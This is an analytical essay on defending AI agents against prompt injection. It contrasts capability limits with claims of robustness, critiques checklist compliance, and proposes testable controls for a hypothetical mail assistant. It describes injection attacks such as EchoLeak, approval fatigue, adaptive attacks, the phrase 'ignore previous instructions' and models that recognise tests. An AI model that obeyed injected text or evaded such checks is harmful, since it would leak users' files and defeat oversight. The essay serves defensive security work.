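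The case against strict limits is that a user who has to specify every step might as well do the task by hand. Ma and colleagues note that in typical requests, the details or even the choice of action depend on what the agent finds, as when a user says "do everything on my to-do list". An agent needs broad access to handle such a request, and the harder benchmark shows what happens without it. A company that buys a strictly limited agent may soon switch the limits off and lose their protection.

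Better models strengthen this argument. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 1.8% to 0.5%, but it also lowered the agent's task completion rate by 30 percentage points. Suppose one request in 1,000 exposes the agent to an attack. Per million requests, CaMeL then prevents about 13 successful attacks, and the user loses about 298,000 completed tasks. If each completed task is worth $2, a successful attack would have to cost more than about $46,000 for CaMeL to be worth using.

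That estimate is rough, because the attack rates come from a handful of successes and a more determined attacker would raise the unprotected rate more than the protected one. Still, it shows why the answer depends on what the agent can reach. A bad summary rarely costs $46,000, but a fraudulent payment or a leaked confidential contract can cost far more. Without an upper limit on the loss, an owner can't show that the extra work is worth the risk.

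An agent is not safe just because broad access makes it useful. If a task needs access that nobody can limit, and a successful attack would do irreversible damage, the owner should refuse to automate it. Otherwise, a named person should openly accept the risk, knowing what a stranger could do through the agent. David C's advice on residual risk is much the same.

This reply is persuasive for payments, confidential files and control over other people's accounts, but less so for low-stakes work, where people already accept occasional mistakes from software and from one another. Most owners can set different limits for different tasks. The mail assistant could send a standard reply under strict rules, research a new supplier on the open web without access to private files, and prepare a payment that the user completes by hand.

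Some tasks require a stranger's text to cause an action, as when the user asks the assistant to add any meeting request to the calendar. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, but people who see many such questions tend to stop reading them, and an attacker can write the request to look routine. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them can be made secure. The owner can accept an occasional false meeting on a calendar, but if the same kind of request could release money, the owner would have to give up the automation or accept that a well-written email might trigger a payment.

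## Does putting prompt injection on a checklist produce compliance theater?

The owner of a mail assistant often has to justify its protections to people such as a customer's purchasing team, an insurer or an auditor, who tend to work from a checklist. Critics call this compliance theater because a company can satisfy these reviewers without a matching reduction in its risk. A control that stops only some attacks is not theater if everyone who relies on it knows its limits, but a buyer or manager may wrongly assume that a ticked box means more protection than the control provides.

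A false sense of safety can even raise the risk. Suppose a filter halves the share of attacks that succeed, and the mail assistant passes its review. The owner then lets the assistant send files as well as write summaries, so a successful attack does ten times as much damage. The expected damage is now 0.5 × 10 = 5 times what it was before the filter.

### A yes-or-no answer to a question of degree

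Large companies send suppliers security questionnaires before signing a contract. Peretz reports in *Your Vercel AI SDK App vs the OWASP LLM Top 10* that companies now use these forms to ask how a supplier addresses OWASP's list, and that some suppliers answer by claiming "100%" coverage.

How well an assistant is protected against prompt injection depends on what attackers try and what the assistant can reach, and a box marked "yes" records neither. The mail assistant's owner could truthfully answer "yes" because of one line of instructions, or because the assistant had no way to send mail.

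OWASP identifiers such as LLM06 change meaning between editions, so Respan advises assessors to record the edition beside each finding. It also advises them to report untested categories as untested rather than include them in a pass.

Vague wording is a harder problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory (2026)* examined ASB 018, a standard for auditing probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The researchers compared the standard with five published audit reports and found many gaps between what it was meant to achieve and the audits it allowed. The standard used vague language, left key concepts undefined, and let auditors assess interdependent things separately.

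That last fault would matter a great deal for the mail assistant. An auditor might confirm that the file search requires a login, that a filter scans incoming mail and that the company logs outgoing messages, and pass all three. But the danger comes from one model being able to search files, read incoming mail and send messages, and an auditor who checks each function separately could miss it. OWASP's 2026 edition does tell developers to check for this combination, so a checklist can avoid this fault.

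### Buying a guardrail to close the item

Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, describes how a company might come to treat a purchase as a solution. A vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's models and shows the head of security alarming results. The vendor then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack. The head of security signs a large contract, and the company now has both the problem and an answer to it on record.

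Sander Schulhoff admits that this story is somewhat speculative, but he ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models, and worked on the study in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences. He has two objections to the sale. First, no current model resists every attack, so the attack tool will always find something, and the demonstration reveals little about this particular customer. Second, the guardrail's high score usually comes from a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other systems.

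Some of his other arguments are weaker. He calculates that even a guardrail that stops 99% of attacks leaves more possible prompts than anyone could test in the age of the universe. The same is true of the lies someone could tell a bank clerk, and in both cases the risk depends on how quickly an attacker finds one that works. He also says that guardrails do not deter attackers, but his evidence comes from organised challenges, where the entrants had set out to beat the guardrail. A thief might move on to an easier target.

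Schulhoff is also too reassuring about ordinary products. He tells companies that a chatbot that retrieves documents raises no concern of this kind if they set their data permissions properly. But in the EchoLeak attack, an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's files, which it had permission to read.

Schulhoff also has something to sell. His post ends by advertising courses in attacking AI systems, a certification exam and private testing for companies. A reader who concludes that security products are useless and real expertise is scarce would be a natural customer. But he calls observability, compliance and governance "very important and useful", and criticizes the products that companies buy to pass compliance checks.

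### Tests that keep passing

Peretz's own tool is an example of a test that can keep passing while attackers change their methods. It is a linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. One of its rules requires developers to pass a user's text through a validation function before the text reaches the model. Peretz acknowledges that the linter can confirm that such a function exists but can't prove that it defeats injection. A function that did almost nothing could therefore satisfy the rule, and would still satisfy it as attacks changed.

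Peretz mocks vendors who claim to cover all ten OWASP categories, and says his linter "genuinely catches" eight. He excludes supply chain attacks and data poisoning because they don't appear as patterns in the code. By that standard, prompt injection hardly belongs among the eight. The linter can usefully catch a careless mistake, such as building the developer's instructions out of text the user typed, but a buyer can't learn from it whether the mail assistant would follow a stranger's instructions.

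Requirements can also go out of date and do harm. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, found that the US tax authority's security standard still required organisations to expire passwords regularly, although research had shown that this leads people to write new passwords down near their desks. Organisations that knew about the problem still had to expire passwords to pass. A checklist that required a filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would go out of date in the same way, and David C already tells companies to be wary of such filters.

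Audit timing creates a related problem. Stevens and colleagues cite evidence that many organisations do compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. New York City's cyber security agency spent about four months preparing for one inspection. An AI product can change much faster than the audit cycle, because its supplier may replace the model or its owner may connect a new tool the week after the auditors leave.

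### Letting the audit carry the responsibility

In 2018 Ohio passed a law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes the hope behind such laws that following a standard could be a simple way to show reasonable care. This protection gives companies a good reason to adopt the framework, but once they qualify, the law gives them little reason to spend more on risks that the framework covers only in general terms. If the mail assistant then leaked customers' documents, the customers might have no claim, even if nobody had considered whether the assistant should be able to write to strangers.

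Repeated audits may also make a known weakness seem normal. Willison (2025) summarises an essay by the researcher Johann Rehberger on the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's phrase for what happens when an organisation ignores a safety rule and gets away with it. The unsafe habit gradually becomes part of the organisation's culture, and this works until there is a disaster. People have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on this kind of failure. Rehberger thinks the same is happening with AI, because companies deploy systems they know are open to prompt injection and nothing terrible follows.

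A checklist could make this worse. A manager might think hard before accepting the risk of the mail assistant in the first year, but by the third year the auditor might check only that the signed acceptance is still on file.

A year without an incident is still some evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how many capable attackers have tried. Every shuttle launch strained the weak part, whereas a mail assistant can run for years without a serious attack. Its owner would learn more from records of attempted attacks than from the absence of a disaster.

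### Asking a person to approve

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-risk actions, and an assessor can easily confirm that a product asks for approval. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code (2026)* describes a test of how well such approval works. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in which Claude Code asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect, but the testers did not know that.

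Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands. The classifier behind Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

The testers also added almost nothing to the automated classifier. They refused only six commands that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A company that listed both controls would appear to have two layers of protection, but the testers would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

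The result suits Anthropic, which ran the study to justify making auto mode the default in a product it sells. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The study used obviously dangerous commands and did not test injected requests that look like normal work, such as sending a file to a plausible address. Those requests might get past people and classifiers more often.

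Even with these reservations, a gap this large is strong evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People seem to pay more attention to an occasional question about the direction of their work, though many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. An assessor could therefore ask how many requests a user sees in a day and how many the user refuses, which is more informative than checking that an approval button exists.

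Some of the people behind the lists share these doubts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, criticised reliance on human approval at an OWASP event. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the commands.

Auto mode could itself become compliance theater if a customer named it on a questionnaire as the answer to prompt injection, because that would claim more than Anthropic does. Willison quotes an Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, who joked that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". But when Rehberger reported his attack later that month, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier,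 and that the real boundary is isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

### What payment-card certificates were worth

Companies that handle payment cards have worked under a detailed security standard, PCI DSS, since 2004, and their experience provides some of the best evidence on what a certificate means. Most online shops prove compliance by filling in a questionnaire about themselves and passing a remote scan every quarter, while only larger businesses need a visit from an auditor.

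Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a test shop that could contain any of 35 flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner was supposed to be able to check. They bought scans from six services, and all six certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. Some issued certificates even after finding a problem that the scanning guidelines treat as an automatic failure. None of the officially approved vendors detected SQL injection.

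The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one disqualifying violation. Part of the explanation is technical. Scanners have to avoid aggressive tests that might disrupt a live shop, and most of the general-purpose scanners the team tried missed the same flaws. The results are from 2019, and the scanners may have improved since. But if certifiers could miss a flaw as old and well understood as SQL injection, a buyer has little reason to trust a cheap remote scan for prompt injection.

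Stevens and colleagues went line by line through three security standards, which covered tax records, payment cards and the electricity grid. They asked what could go wrong in an organisation that followed every word, and found 148 concerns. One standard, for example, explained how to restore a system from a backup after an attack, but didn't require anyone to check whether the attacker had also got into the backup.

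Four compliance experts reviewed 49 of these concerns, confirming 36, calling 10 plausible and rejecting three. The researchers had chosen more of the serious concerns for review, so the experts may not have confirmed the same share of the rest. All four had seen auditors use such documents as line-by-line checklists, a use that NIST says nobody intended.

However, the study assumed that organisations do only what the standard requires. The New York experts rejected two concerns because the city already did more than that, including encrypting whole tax records. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports that organisations add their own measures to fill the gaps they see in compliance programmes. The standard's flaws do less damage in these organisations because they treat it as a starting point.

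The best-known failure is the American retailer Target, which auditors certified in September 2013. In November, attackers began a breach that exposed 40 million payment cards. The case shows that a certified company can still be breached, but not how often certification prevents breaches. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, note that earlier research found the standard can reduce card fraud, and that only 32.4% of organisations fully complied with it in 2022. They recommend tougher sanctions and an independent supervisor. Tougher sanctions would help if companies are ignoring good rules. But if the scanners still overlooked serious flaws, sanctions might mainly produce more certificates, so the supervisor would also have to test the scanners.

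### A short list that seems to work

The evidence for the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is more encouraging. The scheme requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. A company can get certified through a self-assessment that an outside body verifies, or pay for a higher level that includes independent testing.

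*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, the first evaluation of the scheme's effectiveness, found that the controls seem to work well against the threats they were designed for, which are remote attacks using widely available tools. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches and marked where a control could have stopped each one. The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the first stage. Stopping attackers who got further in would also have required measures such as backups and monitoring. The reconstructions show what the controls can do when a company applies them properly, but not whether certified companies do so.

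Insurance data come closer to measuring real results. *Pye Tait Consulting's Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation (2024)*, which the government commissioned, cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. A minister later put the figure at 92%, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so the scheme probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Pye Tait Consulting found that many certified organisations thought they would have adopted the controls anyway, though it suspected some overconfidence.

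Other official figures need careful reading. Pye Tait Consulting states that the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities in a 2015 study, but Badva and colleagues report that the controls fully dealt with 131 out of 200, or 65.5%. The higher figure may include vulnerabilities that the controls only partly dealt with. Among companies that used the scheme to manage supplier risks, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents, while 57% found it too hard to tell.

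*Mind the security gap*, a 2023 University of Strathclyde thesis, is much more critical. It examined the scheme's questions and tests, surveyed large organisations, and concluded that buyers could not rely on either level as independent assurance. It also noted high-profile attacks on organisations that held a certificate at the time. These findings are compatible with the insurance data, because a scheme can reduce common attacks across thousands of companies and still be weak evidence that a particular supplier is safe.

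Cyber Essentials lists specific measures that are known to block common attacks, and it does not promise protection against skilled, targeted ones. A prompt injection checklist could accurately make the same limited claim for model training and filters, which stop many crude injections. But an injection is just text, so once a skilled attacker finds wording that works, anyone can copy it, and a sophisticated attack may soon become common.

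### How SQL injection declined

Both sides could cite SQL injection as an example. David C's post says that it was first described in the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that the flaw is now rare in websites because a decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults and methods. The post gives no figures, and Badva and colleagues' sample of recent breaches still included cases that they classed under SQL injection and password guessing.

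OWASP published its first Top 10 for web applications in 2003, so on this timeline attacks kept rising for about seven years after a well-known list warned developers. The web was growing quickly, and the rise might have been steeper without the list. Still, awareness alone was not enough to stop it. Safer defaults helped because they didn't depend on every programmer remembering the warning.

The lists probably contributed to those defaults. Maintainers of programming tools need a good reason to change how the tools behave, and a flaw that appears on every security list is one. Nobody can say how much of the change came from the lists and how much from the break-ins.

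Security checklists could point developers to parameterised queries as a remedy for SQL injection. They have no comparable remedy for prompt injection, so people who have to complete the checklist item use whatever is available, often a filter or an approval button.

### The case for keeping it on the list

Defenders of the lists can argue that they raise awareness. Even experienced web developers often misunderstand prompt injection, according to David C. An entry at the top of a famous list reaches people who will never read a research paper, and it gives engineers and buyers a common name for the problem.

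Lists also bring in money and staff. One organisation that Stevens and colleagues worked with had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone, which critics may call waste. But a recognised requirement also gives a security engineer a much stronger case for delaying a product launch. Pye Tait Consulting found that 76% of Cyber Essentials users had gone on to take further security measures. The figure is self-reported, and these companies may have cared more about security to begin with, but it does not suggest that most of them stopped once they had the certificate.

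Demand from buyers may be the strongest part of the case. In a Pye Tait Consulting survey, 35% of companies said their main reason for first seeking a certificate was that government contracts required it. The Record reports that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations held one in early 2024, which suggests that few companies act without such pressure. The NCSC describes a wealth-management firm that required certification across its network of partner businesses and saw about 80% fewer security incidents. This is one success story that the scheme's backers chose to publish, but it shows how one large customer can change the behaviour of many small suppliers. A buyer could likewise require its suppliers to explain what their agents can do.

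Organisations without a certificate can be overconfident too. Pye Tait Consulting found that organisations without Cyber Essentials were about as confident in their security as those with it, but less worried about an attack, rating their concern at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among certified organisations. Some companies said the certification process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the checklist were compliance theater.

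People can also use a checklist and be frank about its limits. David C, who expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk, arranges the NCSC's advice to match ETSI's baseline standard. The advice covers awareness, design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. The NCSC tells companies to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. It also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and may leave traces before one succeeds. An assessor could check most of this without pretending that the model is immune.

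Both sides argue mainly by analogy with older schemes. Direct evidence would come from comparing how often injections succeed at companies that use OWASP's LLM list and at similar companies that don't. Schulhoff's post doesn't include this comparison, and neither do OWASP's incident data, which only count incidents by type. Insurers made roughly this comparison for Cyber Essentials. They could do the same for AI agents if they recorded which customers run them, what the agents can access and which controls were in place when a claim arose.

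## Could a framework require limits on capability instead of claims of robustness?

An assessor can confirm what an application lets a deceived model do, but not that the application is "protected against prompt injection". Critics of the checklists want limits on what a deceived model can do, as do some of the companies that sell the models. OpenAI tells enterprise customers that authorisation rules must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. The two sides could therefore agree on a checklist that requires such limits.

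### Rewriting the item for the mail assistant

If a customer's questionnaire contains the item "The application is protected against prompt injection", the mail assistant's owner could replace it with five requirements.

| Requirement | Evidence for a pass | Evidence for a fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools.** Once the assistant has opened mail from outside the company, the application blocks file search and sending for the rest of the session. The assistant can still save a draft. | The application refuses both actions in a test session. | Either action works, or works again after the assistant saves the outside text as a note and reopens it. |
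| **Destinations.** Messages go only to addresses the owner has approved, and the application never loads outside images or links. | Nothing reaches a mailbox and a web server that the assessor controls. | Something arrives, perhaps through an approved service where anyone can open an account. |
| **Authorisation.** Sending a file or approving a new address needs the user's consent to the exact details. | The application refuses to act when the assessor changes the file or address after the user consents. | The user sees only the model's description, or one consent works twice. |
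| **Log.** The application records every attempted action, what the model had read, which rule applied and the result. | The assessor can reconstruct a test attack from the log alone. | The log omits blocked actions, or the assistant can edit it. |
| **Residual risk.** A named manager accepts in writing what a stranger could still achieve. | The statement lists specific harms and matches the current tools. | The statement is generic, or is older than one of the tools. |

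The assessor can test the first three without writing a clever injection, by replacing the model with a short script that requests whatever an attacker would want, such as a search for confidential files followed by a message to a stranger. The script stands in for a model that an attacker has completely fooled. If the application blocks the script's requests, it will also block the same requests from the real model, whatever wording an attacker uses.

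The number of checks is also manageable. If the assistant has 12 tools, the assessor can try all 12 after the assistant opens an outside email. The details of each request vary more, so the assessor should also try awkward cases, such as a second recipient in the copy field or an address that differs from an approved one by a single character. The assessor should ideally run the whole attack, from the first email to the last request, because controls that pass when tested separately can still fail together.

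The tools requirement makes some legitimate tasks less convenient. A user who wants to answer a customer's enquiry with the right brochure has to attach it by hand, because opening the enquiry blocks file search. An owner who finds this too restrictive could use a design like CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, and the assessor would then test that design's policies instead.

Some risks remain for the manager to accept, such as a falsified summary, a misleading draft that the user sends without reading carefully, or hostile text that the user pastes in. The manager should have authority over the data at stake, since someone who would not bear the loss can accept the risk too easily.

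### What OWASP's verification standard requires

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) already contains much of this. The chapter *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, from an April 2026 draft, covers agents. *AI Security Controls Inventory*, from a March draft, summarises the controls in all the chapters. The table sorts some of the requirements by what passing them would establish.

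| Draft requirement | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Screen outside input with an injection detector (2.1.1) | A filter exists, but its detection rate is unknown |
| Make system and developer instructions override the user's (2.1.2) | A robustness claim about the model |
| Restrict outbound traffic to approved destinations and log it (4.3.5) | A limit |
| Block irreversible actions until a person approves them (9.2.1) | A limit that depends on the person's attention |
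| Run each tool in a sandbox with only the access it needs (9.3.1) | A limit |
| Enforce rules on which tools and parameter values an agent may use (9.6.1) | A limit |
| Have software make access decisions, "never" the model (9.6.4) | A limit |
| Test with adaptive attacks that try to evade detection (11.6.4) | A measurement of robustness |

Small changes in wording can decide whether a requirement is testable. In what seems to be an older draft, OWASP only wanted irreversible actions to "require explicit human-in-loop approval", which a company might satisfy with a written policy. The April draft calls for a gate in the running software that blocks the action until approval arrives, which an assessor can test by trying to get past it.

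The draft's assurance levels also matter to a buyer. Level 1 includes the detector and several limits, such as the approval gate. Level 2 adds the requirements that approval requests show the full recipient and other details, that each approval works only once, and that the model can't override access checks. A supplier could therefore meet Level 1 with an approval screen that cuts off the end of the attacker's address. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for systems that process personal data, so the mail assistant's buyer should ask for at least that level.

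A more serious gap is that the chapter doesn't explicitly list whether an agent has just read untrusted text among the factors for deciding its permissions. At Level 2, the software must reconsider those permissions at every call, based on factors such as the user, the kind of data, the time and the risk. An assessor could therefore pass a mail assistant that keeps every permission after opening a stranger's email, as long as the user normally allowed each action. OWASP already advises developers to check for this combination in its 2026 Top 10, and could close this gap by turning that advice into a testable requirement.

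OWASP changed some of the text before releasing version 1.0. In the draft, requirement 9.4.4 covered both rotating agents' credentials and revoking them quickly after a compromise. In the final version, rotation has its own requirement, 9.4.3. To prevent confusion, OWASP recommends citing the version with the number, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". LRQA reports that the final version of the chapter still covers human approval, tool isolation and authorisation while the agent is running.

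*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a review of a draft of AISVS, welcomes the standard but objects that OWASP sets no way to judge whether the required detector is good enough. It also criticises OWASP for leaving tests for evaluation awareness until Level 3. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, which might lead it to behave better than it would in normal use. The review concludes that this makes every verification result suspect. That is a good reason to distrust tests of the model's behaviour, but it goes too far for limits, because software that compares an address with a list gives the same answer whether or not the model recognises the test.

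A good standard can also be reduced to a form that developers fill in. The security firm Blueinfy explains in *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) that it sends AISVS questionnaires to development teams before or during implementation, and it reports fewer redesigns as a result. It gives no figures, but early questions probably help, since removing a tool is easier before anyone depends on it. One of the firm's sample questions is whether an agent can use privileged tools without sufficient authorisation, which a developer can answer by pointing to a limit. But another is what controls prevent prompt injection, and a developer could answer that by naming a filter.

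### The maturity model and the control standard

In June 2026, OWASP published a different kind of framework, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, in its report on the state of agent security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes it as a decision tool for organisations that deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* explains that the model has two scales. One runs from AT0, for AI that staff use without permission, to AT5, for agents the organisation has built and controls itself. The other measures governance from Level 0, where it is improvised, to Level 3, where the organisation treats agents as critical infrastructure and has kill switches and live dashboards.

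The model can show a company that its agents need more oversight than it provides, but assigning a level doesn't test a limit or a robustness claim. A kill switch would stop the mail assistant only after somebody noticed a problem, and by then the confidential document might have leaked. Saleme objects that nobody validates the level an organisation claims. The objection is fair if a buyer treats the level as evidence, but matters less if a company uses the model privately to plan its work.

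The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is much closer to the mail assistant's actual operation. A group of contributors launched it in May 2026, and OWASP later took it over. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a common way for agent platforms to expose hooks, points where outside software can intervene. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, by one of the contributors, explains the mechanism. Before the assistant sends a message, its host software passes the tool, the recipient, the user's identity and the earlier conversation to a "guardian", which can permit, deny, change, ask about or defer the action.

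Whether this is a limit depends on how the guardian works. If it compares the recipient with an approved list, an assessor can test it with a script. If it is a language model that judges whether the message looks suspicious, it is another guardrail, and its owner can only claim that it is robust.

Microsoft has a separate project with a similar name and the same initials, the *Agent Control Specification*. Its tutorial puts a policy check around an email tool. The policy software returns a verdict before and after each call, and the host application enforces it, so an assessor has to check both that the policy produces a "deny" verdict and that the application obeys it. The specification also provides for labels on data and for "fail-closed" handling of errors. An assessor could test the error handling by switching off the policy software and confirming that the assistant can no longer send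 mail. Microsoft still classes the project as a preview and may change it.

### Who could enforce such requirements?

OWASP has no legal power, but auditors and large buyers treat its material as a baseline, as Respan points out. OWASP suggests that buyers cite specific AISVS requirements when they evaluate suppliers. A customer could go further by writing the destinations requirement into a contract and reserving the right to repeat the script test.

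In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of the announced terms mentions prompt injection. The January standards might, but an audit of OpenAI's internal controls would not normally cover how a customer has set up a mail assistant. The audit could still help that customer if the auditor checked that OpenAI's own limits, such as Lockdown Mode, work as described.

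The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article covers inputs designed to make a model err, though it does not mention prompt injection. It also calls for measures appropriate to the risk, which could include limits on capability. Pillar Security's *No Action Authorization Policy Defined* links Article 15 to an agent that logs in once and then makes 200 tool calls in half an hour without further checks. This is a vendor's interpretation, not a court's, and part of its proposed remedy is to rely on an agent's automatic approval mode for routine actions.

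The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A supplier should confirm which date is in force before planning an assessment.

An ordinary mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would give the five requirements little direct force there. A system that scores CVs would count as high-risk, and its supplier would have a duty under Article 15 that limits on capability can only partly meet. But the Act lets most suppliers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body checking it in advance.

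### Empty policies, stale inventories and small firms

A company can fake a limit as easily as it can buy a useless filter. It could install every ACS hook, log every verdict and have the guardian permit everything. OWASP's sample code for a related standard has an operator give the guardian a list of policy names, such as "data-protection". An assessor who saw only the name would not learn what the policy blocks. The assessor should test actions that the application must refuse, and check the approved list for entries that cover whole domains or anyone in the address book. These checks make a limit harder to fake than a robustness claim, because a policy that permits everything fails the first forbidden request.

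Inventories of tools go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance expects independent assessments after significant changes as well as on a schedule, according to its *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) includes a live inventory that updates when an agent's models, tools, memory or data sources change, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 exposes the runtime governance gap*. But a live inventory can only list agents that report to it, so it misses those that staff use without permission.

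A better safeguard is to block any tool that is not on the list. A missing entry would then make the assistant less useful and someone would complain, whereas in an ordinary inventory it goes unnoticed. The manager's acceptance of residual risk should also lapse when the owner adds a tool. OWASP excludes risk management from AISVS, so a company has to take this requirement from elsewhere. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* has auditors look for formal sign-off from a senior executive and a named owner, but this applies to a company's audit policies, not to the harm an agent could do.

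The worry that strict rules favour large firms is partly justified. AISVS has 191 requirements, and *The First Real Standard for AI Security*, though enthusiastic about the draft, found even Level 1 substantial. It also estimates that teams renting a model from a supplier control perhaps 10% of what the draft covers. That figure is a guess, but these teams do control only a small share, and the review sensibly proposes separate paths for suppliers and their customers. Companies that sell agent security have contributed to ACS and sponsor OWASP's AI project, so they may benefit if the rules become too complicated to follow without their products.

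Still, limits probably burden small firms less than robustness claims do. A firm with three developers can remove the mail assistant's ability to write to strangers in an afternoon, but it can't hire skilled attackers to test every new version of the model. A framework could help by starting with a few requirements like the five above and adding the rest only for agents that can do more damage. Suppliers could also ship products with the limits on by default, as makers of database tools did with safer queries.

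### Where robustness rates still belong

An assessment still needs robustness results for harms that no limit on capability prevents, such as a false summary or an inflated CV score. It should report these as attack success rates under a stated adaptive test. An entry for the CV system might read: "Attackers who knew the defence and could revise each CV up to 200 times raised a weak candidate's score above the interview threshold in 6 of 60 scenarios." The entry would also include the model version and the system's accuracy on honest CVs.

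A recruiter can use such a rate to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose five of the 300 applicants for each job submit attacks as good as the testers'. At a success rate of 10% (6 in 60), the system would give about one undeserved interview for every two jobs. Real applicants can't see their scores and revise 200 times, so the true figure may well be lower. The recruiter might accept this risk if a person reads every shortlisted CV, but not if the system also makes the job offers.

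A framework shouldn't set one maximum attack success rate for every product, because suppliers would have a reason to test against weak attackers and the right threshold depends on the task. It could instead standardise how testers conduct and report the test, and leave the named manager to decide whether the result is good enough. The mail assistant should have to meet the destinations requirement even if its rate is low. If the supplier replaced the model, the approved list would still work, but testers would have to measure the rate again.
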